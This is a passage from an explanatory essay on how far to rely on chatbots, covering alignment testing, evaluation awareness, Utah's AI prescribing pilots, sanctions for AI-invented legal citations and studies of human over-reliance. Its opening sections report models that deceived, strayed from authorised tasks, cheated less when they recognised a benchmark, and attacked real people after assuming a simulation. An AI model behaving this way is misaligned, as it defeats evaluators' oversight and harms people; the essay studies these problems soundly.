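In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of such tests. It had planned to release the model in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

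The decision shows that OpenAI can now stop a release because of a model's behaviour, as it promised after the GPT-4o update. It doesn't prove that the tests catch most faults, since nobody outside the company can count the ones they miss.

Withholding a model doesn't repair it either. OpenAI avoided releasing a model that it considered worse, but the one it released in November, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed only about as well as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to company findings that Mowshowitz quotes.

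### When a model suspects a test

Tests are useful only if a model behaves in them roughly as it will with the public, and models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

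A model can suspect it is being tested without changing its behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test had shaped Mythos 5.2's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic found such cases in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post complains that Anthropic gave little idea of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

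Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings it comes across while working. All six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae. They mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs, but in only 5% to 23% of real cases.

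Success seems to have depended more on how a model interpreted the test's purpose than on whether it noticed the test. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that they should respect the warning, but in only 22.8% of runs where they took the warning for a malicious instruction that they should resist.

An experiment supports this explanation. Telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose of the evaluation moved their scores strongly in opposite directions. The tests were matched only approximately to real cases, and the experiment covered six models from one company, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

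A small experiment on an Anthropic model had the opposite result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions opened with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a quick test in a single artificial setting, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If the pattern is general, though, Fable 5.2 will look more honest in tests it recognises than it is elsewhere.

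A developer therefore can't correct for test awareness by lowering every score a little, since some models may look worse in tests and others better. More realistic tests help. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a tool that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models considered whether they were being tested much less often in it than in a standard auditing program. But OpenAI has found that a setting that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic also accepts that its models may notice tests more consistently than its researchers can tell.

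Models can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security exercises, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people uninvolved in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. In some versions it attacked even though, when asked directly, it said that this would harm real people. They advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model reasoned that the situation was simulated.

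Monitoring a model in use avoids part of this problem, because the developer sees it doing real work. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

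### Easier than correcting false statements?

Known kinds of erratic behaviour are probably easier to correct than false statements about obscure facts. When Gemma names Sydney to agree with someone, it can already produce the right answer, and training only has to make it do so under pressure. A model that invents a stranger's birthday has no right answer to give. It can learn to decline, but He and colleagues found that training hardly helped a model choose which obscure questions to decline. There is also no equivalent of the singleton bound for flattery.

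Erratic behaviour can also be quicker to undo than invented facts. OpenAI restored an earlier GPT-4o in about a day, and xAI could delete Grok's instructions. A company can't stop its chatbot inventing birthdays by restoring the previous model, because that model invented them too.

Finding erratic behaviour is harder than correcting it. A tester can check a date against a record, but few would have thought to count a model's mentions of goblins before users complained about them. A false date is also equally false in a test and in real use, whereas a model that recognises a test may flatter or cheat less in it than it does with the public. A low rate of erratic behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of how a model behaves in real use than a low rate of factual errors.

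No study has yet compared the two problems on equal terms in a leading model. A fair comparison would use one model and two sets of questions. The first set would contain questions the model gets right ten times out of ten when asked neutrally, and testers would count how often a rewording, a long conversation or an insistent user changes the answer. The second would contain questions the model often gets wrong, and testers would count false answers while keeping the share of questions it answers fixed. The developer would then spend the same amount of training on each problem.

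If changed answers fell by a larger percentage than false ones, that would be good evidence that erratic behaviour is easier to correct. The improvement would have to appear in anonymised samples of real conversations as well as in tests, and last through the model's next update. OpenAI has begun tracking the difference between its safety tests and real use, one of the measurements this comparison would need.

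## Four rules for deciding how far to rely on a chatbot

Until developers correct these faults, anyone who uses a chatbot has to decide which answers to act on at once and which to check first. One rule is to trust an answer according to the confidence stated in it. Another is to go by the chatbot's measured record on that kind of task. A more cautious rule is to treat every answer as unverified and check it according to how much harm a mistake could do. Some people would rather put the responsibility on the companies that make chatbots, the professions that use them and the regulators, because an ordinary user may lack the time or knowledge to check.

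### What a check is worth

A check is worth making when

chance of error × share of errors the check catches × loss > cost of checking

The left side is the loss that a check prevents on average. Suppose a firm has 100 answers from a chatbot, and 5 are wrong. Each error that gets through costs $500, and a check costs $10 and catches 80% of errors. If the firm checks nothing, it loses $2,500. If it checks everything, it spends $1,000 and loses $500 to the one error it misses, for a total of $1,500.

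Now suppose a signal marks 10 of the answers as doubtful, and these contain 4.1 of the 5 errors on average. Checking only those 10 costs $100 and catches about 3.3 errors. The other 1.7 cost $860, so the total is $960. Each of the remaining 90 answers has a 1% chance of being wrong. Checking one would cost $10 and prevent an average loss of $4, so the firm is right to leave them alone. With these figures, a check pays for itself once the chance of error passes 2.5%.

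The formula applies to an answer that someone already has. Whether to ask the chatbot at all depends on the alternative. If the firm checks every answer, it pays $15 an answer in checks and missed errors. An employee who did the work unaided for $12 an answer and got 2% wrong would cost it $22 an answer once errors are counted. Ibrahim and colleagues describe earlier models of reliance in which people make a similar comparison, weighing how likely the system is to be right, how likely they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake.

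The formula ignores right answers that a check wrongly rejects. It also requires putting a price on the loss, which is easy for a wrong invoice and hard for a missed vote. Still, the formula helps show where the rules differ. Stated confidence and measured records both help estimate the chance of error, while checking by the stakes focuses on the loss. Courts and regulators can change the loss itself by raising the penalty for people who skip a check.

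### Following the chatbot's stated confidence

A chatbot's stated confidence takes almost no effort to get and applies to a single answer, whereas a track record is an average over many. The firm could check every answer with a stated confidence below 97.5% and accept the rest. If the model were well calibrated, this would be equivalent to applying the formula to each answer.

How much the firm saves depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If confidence follows a bell curve in each group and the two curves are equally wide, ten marked answers will include 4.1 of the 5 errors when the AUROC is about 0.96. Meyer and colleagues found AUROCs that high for two recent models, though each had made fewer than ten mistakes. The table shows what the firm would pay if the AUROC were lower.

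| AUROC | Errors among the 10 marked answers | Total cost if the firm checks only those 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (chance) | 0.5 | $2,400 |
| 0.56 | 0.7 | about $2,320 |
| 0.8 | 2.1 | about $1,760 |
| 0.96 | 4.1 | $960 |

Sadi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.56 for the hedges in open models' ordinary replies. That signal is too weak to use, so the firm should ignore it and check all 100 answers for $1,500. At 0.8 the signal is useful, but only if the firm checks many more than ten answers. Checking the 50 or so least confident ones would reduce the total cost to about $1,250.

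Poor calibration also costs money. If a model assigns 99% confidence to a group of answers that are right only 94% of the time, the firm will skip checks it ought to make. Ibrahim and colleagues list poor calibration among the causes of over-reliance.

A user who sees "97%" can also check that figure only by finding out how often earlier answers marked 97% were right. Anyone who follows a chatbot's stated confidence is therefore relying on some kind of track record, even if nobody has compiled it.

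### Relying on the measured record

A record is based on what a system did, regardless of how confident it sounded. It can also be specific to a product and a task, as Lee and See thought trust should be. The product can matter a lot. In the October 2026 test of election answers that NPR reported, researchers at the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good used real voters' questions, and Claude and Copilot made three-quarters of the clear errors. Claude was wrong or out of date on a third of the questions about how and when to vote. The average rate for such questions was 13.9%, so someone who knew only that figure would have trusted Claude far too much.

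Many of the errors were harmless, but the researchers judged that 5.9% of the answers about voting could mislead someone into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

Suppose a voter would pay $100 to avoid losing a vote, and looking up the deadline on an official website takes $2 worth of time and catches every error. If 5.9% of a chatbot's answers would mislead the voter into losing the vote, the lookup prevents an average loss of $5.90, so it is worth making unless that rate falls below 2%. The test gives voters a reason to prefer one chatbot to another, but little reason to skip the lookup.

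### What a clean run proves

People easily read too much into a record with no errors in it. If a system gets a share p of its cases wrong, the chance that it gets n cases in a row right is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a chatbot's error rate is 3%, it has a 4.8% chance of getting through 100 cases without an error. By a common convention, an error rate is considered plausible if it gives the observed run at least a 5% chance. So after 100 cases without an error, a rate of up to about 3% is still plausible, and after 500, a rate of up to about 0.6%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answers.

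These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. But someone who wants to stop checking needs the upper limit to be below the error rate at which a check pays for itself. For the firm, that rate is 2.5%, so about 120 clean answers would be enough. If each error cost $50,000 instead of $500, the rate would be 0.025%, and the firm would need about 12,000 clean answers.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

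Utah is applying this kind of reasoning to patients. On 5 October 2026 a New York company, Nolla Health, began offering acne prescriptions that an AI system writes from face scans and a medical questionnaire. For the pilot, which covers eight creams and gels, Utah set aside its law requiring a licensed prescriber, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The app isn't exactly a chatbot, but the state likewise has to decide when to stop checking its prescriptions.

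Doctors review less as the pilot goes on. The stages below come from Nolla's own description, as quoted in ABC's *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The last column applies the arithmetic for clean runs.

| Patients | What doctors review | Error rate still plausible if they find no errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Up to about 3% |
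| Next 400 | One doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Up to about 0.6%, counting all 500 |
| After that | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect | Depends on the size of the samples |

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. In the first stage, the absence of adverse events would show only that the app and two doctors are safe together, because the doctors should have stopped any dangerous prescription before it reached a patient.

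The agreement rate better measures the app by itself, but a hundred patients are too few to estimate it precisely. If the doctors agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. A disagreement also isn't always the app's mistake, since doctors disagree with each other.

Nolla had some evidence before the Utah pilot started. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, who called the first hundred patients "really critically important" but said the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the system agreed with doctors in over 96% of cases in internal tests. That is encouraging, but the company ran the tests itself, and disagreement in up to 4% of cases is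 a lot to leave unexplained.

Sampling will be a weak way to find rare errors. Suppose the app wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and 5 of them were harmful. A 10% sample would have a 41% chance of including at least one. The doctor would learn of other harmful prescriptions if patients reported side effects, and Nolla has to tell the state about adverse events within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

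An error rate of 0.6% might be acceptable for acne creams, because a mistake would do little harm. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and some of the medicines are already sold without a prescription. The pilot also excludes severe acne, oral drugs and patients who are pregnant.

The same rate would be harder to accept in an earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs, for conditions including high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards. If they found no errors in all 1,250, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.24%. But if patients were spread evenly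 across the drugs, each drug would have only six or seven, far too few to reveal a problem with any one of them.

### When a record stops applying

The arithmetic for clean runs holds only if future cases resemble past ones. Chatbots handle some kinds of questions better than others, so a good record can mislead when the mix of questions changes. Suppose a system handles 500 cases without an error, but only 20 of them are of some unusual kind. Its error rate on that kind could plausibly still be as high as about 14%. If a clinic then started sending it mostly cases of that kind, the clinic would have only those 20 relevant cases to judge it by.

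AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* describes a study by the start-up Forum AI in which chatbots made more mistakes about voting procedures than about candidates. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for instance, gave 3 November as Pennsylvania's deadline for requesting a postal ballot, a week after the real one. Someone who had found several answers about candidates to be correct would have trusted the answer about the deadline too much.

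Chatbots' performance can also vary by language. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, found an average difference of 16% between English and Spanish on some general election questions, according to Mundo Now's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026). A record that a newspaper compiles in English may therefore be a poor guide for a Spanish-speaking reader.

A chatbot's record also depends on who marks its answers, which is probably one reason Forum AI's error rate was so far above the one NPR reported. Mundo Now gives a third figure, from the Brennan Center for Justice, which found at least one factual error in 32.5% of election answers. A reader can compare products within one test, but shouldn't take any one test's percentage as the error rate of chatbots in general.

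Even a relevant record goes out of date, because companies keep changing their products. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers, so the one-in-four error rate from October may describe a version that is no longer available. Strictly, the count of error-free cases should restart at zero after each update. But a company could rerun its old cases on the new version and look for changes, which is much quicker than waiting for new cases. If a task needs 12,000 error-free cases to justify unchecked use, though, a product that changes every few months may never reach that number in live service between updates.

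The web changes as well. In late October, three AI tools repeated an unfounded allegation against James Talarico, a Texas Senate candidate. When AFP tried the tools after fact-checkers had debunked it, they cited the fact-checkers. Someone who first tested them a few days later would have found no error.

### Checking according to the stakes

People who trust neither a chatbot's stated confidence nor its record can assume a cautious error rate and consider only what a mistake would cost. If they assume that 10% of answers are wrong, a $10 check that catches 80% of errors is worth making whenever a mistake would cost more than $125. At an assumed rate of 5%, the threshold is $250. By either threshold, the check is worth making for most questions about a tax return but not for most pub-quiz questions.

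This rule still applies when a chatbot is updated or is better at some tasks than others, because it doesn't assume the chatbot is good at any particular task. Ryser and colleagues similarly advise people to treat chatbots as assistants and verify answers according to the context. In their survey, 11% of the respondents who used chatbots said they already adjusted their trust to the situation.

One drawback is that refusing to use any signal means checking everything, which in the firm's example costs $540 more than checking only the answers that a very good signal marks. It is also doubtful that busy people would keep to such a rule.

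A more basic problem is that the person may not be able to check an answer well. A patient can compare a dose with the leaflet in the packet but can't easily judge a diagnosis. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people who let a chatbot do their thinking may lose the skill to do it themselves. The share of errors that a check catches would then fall over the years, even if the person kept checking conscientiously. If it fell from 80% to 30%, checking all of the firm's answers would cost $2,750 in total, more than checking none.

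Users can't check some answers against any source. NPR asked five chatbots to recommend New York candidates to a voter, and all five declined at first. When NPR added that the voter was in a hurry and wanted a quick list matching their politics, all but Gemini supplied one. A voter could look up each candidate's positions but not whom to vote for, and a voter in a hurry is the least likely to look anything up.

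### Putting the duty on institutions

So far the firm has paid for its own mistakes. If $400 of each $500 loss falls on its customers instead, a check still costs the firm $10 but saves it only $4 on average. The firm will therefore stop checking, even though each check would prevent an average loss of $20 to the firm and its customers combined. This is the best argument for a legal or professional duty to check, because better information about the chatbot wouldn't change the firm's decision.

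Courts have had several years to test such a duty on lawyers. In October 2026 a federal judge in Brooklyn, Margo Brodie, ruled on a brief that cited a case an AI tool had invented. The lawyer admitted using the tool to find cases without confirming that the citations were accurate. Brodie held that he had broken Rule 11 of the federal court rules, under which lawyers must read the authorities they rely on and so confirm that they exist (Greenberg Traurig, *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse*, 2026). A new state court rule requires verification that the authorities cited in filings exist and that the citations are accurate (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026).

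It matters that lawyers must read the cases and not just look them up. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that a company called LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors in American filings. About 53% were citations of cases that don't exist, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. A lawyer who only confirms that each case exists will catch about half of these errors.

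Penalties for skipping the check vary widely. Brodie imposed none, since a magistrate judge had already warned the lawyer that he would face sanctions next time. A magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them (Keckley, 2026, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). In New York, a judge who had already ended a case over a lawyer's false citations ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

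Even the smaller sanctions should be enough to make a lawyer check citations. If looking up a citation takes $5 worth of time and catches every invented case, and an invented case leads to a $3,000 sanction, checking is worthwhile when more than one citation in 600 is invented. If only one invented case in ten led to a sanction, checking would still be worthwhile when more than one citation in 60 is invented.

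The French legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court cases in which AI produced false material, mostly invented citations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Legal Reader says the problem is accelerating, because the database had more American cases for the first half of 2026 than for all of 2025. Both can be right if the numbers rose steeply until early 2026 and then began to fall, though later quarters may also look low because Charlotin hasn't found all their cases yet. The true number is higher, because the database doesn't try to cover every fake citation or use of AI in court filings (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*).

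The decline is weak evidence that sanctions work. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and he doesn't consider invented citations a major problem. If sanctions on lawyers were responsible, lawyers' share of the cases should have fallen, because professional discipline doesn't reach people who represent themselves. Canadian figures weakly suggest that it did. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that people without lawyers accounted for 78% of the decisions reviewed in March and 83% in the autumn. Lawyers may have become more careful, or more people without lawyers may have started using chatbots. Canada's total was still rising, with 104 decisions in 2025 and 146 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

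Those percentages also show the limits of a professional duty. In the United States, people representing themselves account for 60% of cases, by LawDistrict's count. They have no licence to lose, and many can't afford a lawyer to check their filings. Judges are understandably lenient, and 77% of the Canadian proceedings ended in a warning or no recorded sanction. Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court, said the courts now have to verify references one by one because filings from people without lawyers, though better written than before, contain more fictitious ones.

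Medicine has a longer tradition of deciding who may do what, but Utah's first attempt went badly. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of its medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), reasoning that doctors were still reviewing every prescription renewal. It added that Doctronic had to show consistent safety at each stage before doctors reviewed less, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. Bressman (2026) called the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*.

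The state later dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list, and it handled Nolla differently. Nolla met the licensing board before its pilot started, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews. It is less clear who is responsible for a prescription that no doctor has seen. Nolla's chief executive said each one will carry a clinician's name, though no person writes it. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, thinks AI tools that practise medicine alone should have to meet the same high standards as people, and doubts that they can.

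Companies that make chatbots have mostly set their own duties. Before the American midterms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published policies on how their chatbots should handle election questions. Microsoft and SpaceX, which runs Grok, didn't, and Meta's election policy doesn't cover its chatbot. A policy doesn't guarantee accurate answers. Anthropic had one, but Claude had the worst record on voting procedures of the three chatbots for which NPR gave figures.

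### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act addresses the risk that human reviewers will approve whatever a machine produces. Under Article 14, companies must supply high-risk systems in a form that lets reviewers disregard or reverse the output. Reviewers must also be able to stay aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much.

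These duties don't apply yet, because an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment, credit, education and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to those in products such as medical devices. Most everyday questions to a chatbot fall outside both groups. Since August 2026 companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but this rule doesn't require companies to disclose an error rate.

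Employers have a lighter duty for now. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), organisations that use AI must take steps to support their staff's understanding of it, but the law no longer requires each person to reach a sufficient level. Stricter requirements on the competence and training of the people in charge of high-risk systems will apply from the same later dates.

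Even then, Article 14 of the law will require that a reviewer be able to catch errors, but it won't set a minimum share of errors to catch. A trained reviewer who knows all about automation bias could still catch very few if the company assigned them 300 decisions an hour.

Systems already in use may also stay exempt for some time, because a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Companies update the models inside their products every few months, so how long they stay exempt will depend largely on which updates regulators count as significant.

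## How people respond to confident and uncertain answers

All four rules assume that people can tell when to accept a chatbot's answer, or will check it when they should. Researchers test this by giving people a mix of right and wrong answers and recording which ones they accept.

### Measuring reliance

Suppose three readers see the same 100 answers, of which 80 are right. Under-reliance is the share of right answers that a reader rejects, and over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that the reader accepts.

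| Reader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 76 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 5% | 70% |
| Ben | 68 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 15% | 20% |
| Carla | 58 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 28% | 70% |

Anna accepts 90 answers and Ben 72, which suggests that Anna trusts the chatbot more but doesn't show which of them uses it better. Carla accepts 72 answers chosen at random. A trust score based on the number of answers accepted would be the same for her and Ben, although she accepts more than three times as many errors. If accepting an answer counts as high confidence and rejecting it as low, the AUROC is 0.63 for Anna, 0.83 for Ben and 0.51 for Carla.

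Whether Ben's caution helps overall depends on how often the chatbot is right. Here he accepts ten fewer errors than Anna but rejects eight more correct answers. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time and both readers kept the same habits, then over 1,000 answers Ben would accept 25 fewer errors than Anna but reject 95 more correct answers.

In most of the experiments below, the researchers chose hard questions or planted errors, so between a quarter and a half of the answers were wrong. Someone who accepts nearly every answer will do badly in such an experiment, but the same habit may do much less harm with a chatbot that is usually right.

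People can also doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and still rely on it. In a review summarised by Analysis Group (2026), O'Laughlin, Blanchard and Garvey distinguish scepticism, verification and reliance, and say that researchers often confuse them.

### What readers can tell from an ordinary reply

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tests how well people can use a model's explanation to judge whether its answer is right. In the first experiment, 122 Americans each read 40 questions with the model's answers and usual explanations, then estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal probabilities, which the readers did not see. The table gives the AUROC for both sets of probabilities.

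| Questions and model | Model's internal probability | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Multiple choice, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Trivia, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers did only slightly better than chance, even though the models had a fairly good signal. On the multiple-choice questions, the readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. All three models are much weaker than current chatbots, so the size of the gap may have changed.

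In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of different lengths. Those from GPT-3.5 were typically 115 words, 34 words, or about nine words long, and the shortest gave only the answer and the model's confidence. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right. The average AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word ones.

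### Explanations that increase reliance

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the rest also read a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. After each of 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

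The explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy. People followed the model slightly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. The researchers had expected reliance to rise with persuasiveness, but it tapered off with the extreme version, perhaps because readers found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

Relying more on the model didn't improve people's accuracy, although it ought to have, since the model was right 70% of the time. A follow-up analysis suggested that this was because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating, but its result fits Steyvers and colleagues' finding that extra text makes people more confident without making them better judges.

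People may feel more confident simply because they have an explanation to read. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), language models stood in for human readers. Explanations of electricity forecasts increased the models' confidence without improving their accuracy on any of five tasks, and the presence of text mattered more than its content. These results are only a reason to run the same test on people.

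### Friendly chatbots

Both a chatbot's arguments and its manner can affect people. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar built a fake health assistant that gave false information, including a claim that ginger could outperform chemotherapy. According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you*, 477 people used it. People put more trust in the version that made small talk, remembered details and typed its replies gradually than in the one that gave instant, impersonal replies.

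Sundar's explanation is that conversation suppresses people's usual assumption that machines lack intuition and judgment. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that this happened even when the information was "ridiculously wrong". The chatty version differed from the other in its small talk, memory and gradual typing, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most.

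Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, varied only the tone of a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with the chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the six answers were wrong. For example, a wrong answer might be that Asian elephants were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, when the correct answer was bottlenose dolphins. About half the participants got a neutral chatbot. The others got the same answers with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further.

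When the answer was wrong, the warm tone raised a typical participant's chance of agreeing with it from about 35% to 53% in the researchers' statistical model.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers. But the estimate for right answers was nearly as large and only just missed significance, so warmth may make people agree more whether the answer is right or wrong. If so, it would increase over-reliance and reduce under-reliance. The warm tone had no significant effect on how often people got the questions right. Someone who rejects the chatbot's wrong answer still has to choose among three others, two of which are also wrong.

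### What hedges do

People are less confident in a model's answer when it is worded with doubt. In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence rose at each step from "not sure" to "sure", for all three models and both kinds of question.

The researchers assigned these phrases without regard to the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of accurate hedges, they then reanalyzed only the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal probability. In those cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably.

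This simulation could understate the benefit. The hedges participants saw were unrelated to which answers were right. People who spent months using a chatbot whose hedges reflected how likely its answers were to be right might learn to pay more attention to them.

However, the matched hedges didn't improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. A reader who suspects that answer B is wrong still has to know which of A, C and D is right, and most participants weren't experts. A hedge is more useful to someone who can look up the answer or skip the question.

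Hedges also mean different things in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 trivia questions in English and 30 in the other language, with only the beginning of a model's reply to each, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. Because nobody saw the model's answer, the choice depended largely on the phrasing.

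The first column below shows how often people relied on confident phrases. The second shows how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used such phrases in a separate multiple-choice test. The researchers multiplied the two to estimate the risk that someone would rely on a confidently worded error.

| Language | Reliance on confident phrases | Confident answers that were wrong | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
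| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

The last column is a rough guide, because the two rates come from different questions and multiplying them assumes that people accept confident wrong answers as often as confident right ones.

GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese than in English, but the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese, where such phrases are a normal part of speech. A developer that translated its chatbot's English hedges word for word would therefore give Japanese readers a weaker warning.

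Rathi and colleagues also report that people rely on plain statements, such as "The answer is...", even more than on confident ones. Most chatbot replies contain no hedge, so readers are likely to treat most of them as certain.

### Who checks, and what they check

Participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment could open any website, and a browser extension recorded where they went. The number who visited sites other than AI tools was:

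| Checked websites for | Participants |
|---|---|
| All six questions | 82 |
| Some questions | 54 |
| No questions | 63 |

Nearly three-quarters of the participants either checked every answer or checked none. The more people trusted chatbots in general, the less likely they were to check. They were not detectably more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one.

The chatbot's answers included links, but the linked pages made up only 1% of the pages people visited outside AI tools. Similarly, few people in the Reuters Institute survey said they regularly click through to the original source.

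Visiting more websites didn't predict more accurate answers either, partly because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict and took the wrong options from common but misleading search results. Looking up a court case or a voting deadline on an official site should work much better.

People who consulted other AI tools got more questions right overall, and the researchers suggest this as a way to check answers. The evidence that this helps is weak, because those people did no better on the questions for which they used the other tools more than usual. They may have been more careful or better at searching.

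Some people try to check an answer by questioning the chatbot that gave it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted errors in a model's replies while 77 people solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. Participants who let many errors through often copied whole passages and skipped the task instructions at the start. Some hesitated over a false statement and asked a follow-up question, but eventually accepted it.

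Users who let fewer errors through had read the task carefully first and edited what they pasted. These are correlations, so making a careless user read the instructions might not help. But the researchers hope software could recognise such behaviour and step in only when someone seems to rely too much on a model.

### Warnings, buttons and pauses

A warning that appears with every answer doesn't show which answers are wrong, but it may still help by making people more careful in general or reminding them to check. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Bo, Wan and Anderson that compared ways of guiding people's reliance on a model as they answered logic questions from an American law school admission test. Disclaimers that stayed on the screen tended to improve how people relied on the model. Other measures, such as highlighting uncertain passages, could reduce over-reliance but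 made people slower.

Giving people a way to check a chatbot's answers may do little by itself. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, simply adding a verification button had almost no effect. People who used the button and saw the evidence trusted the chatbot much less, but only half of those given the choice used it.

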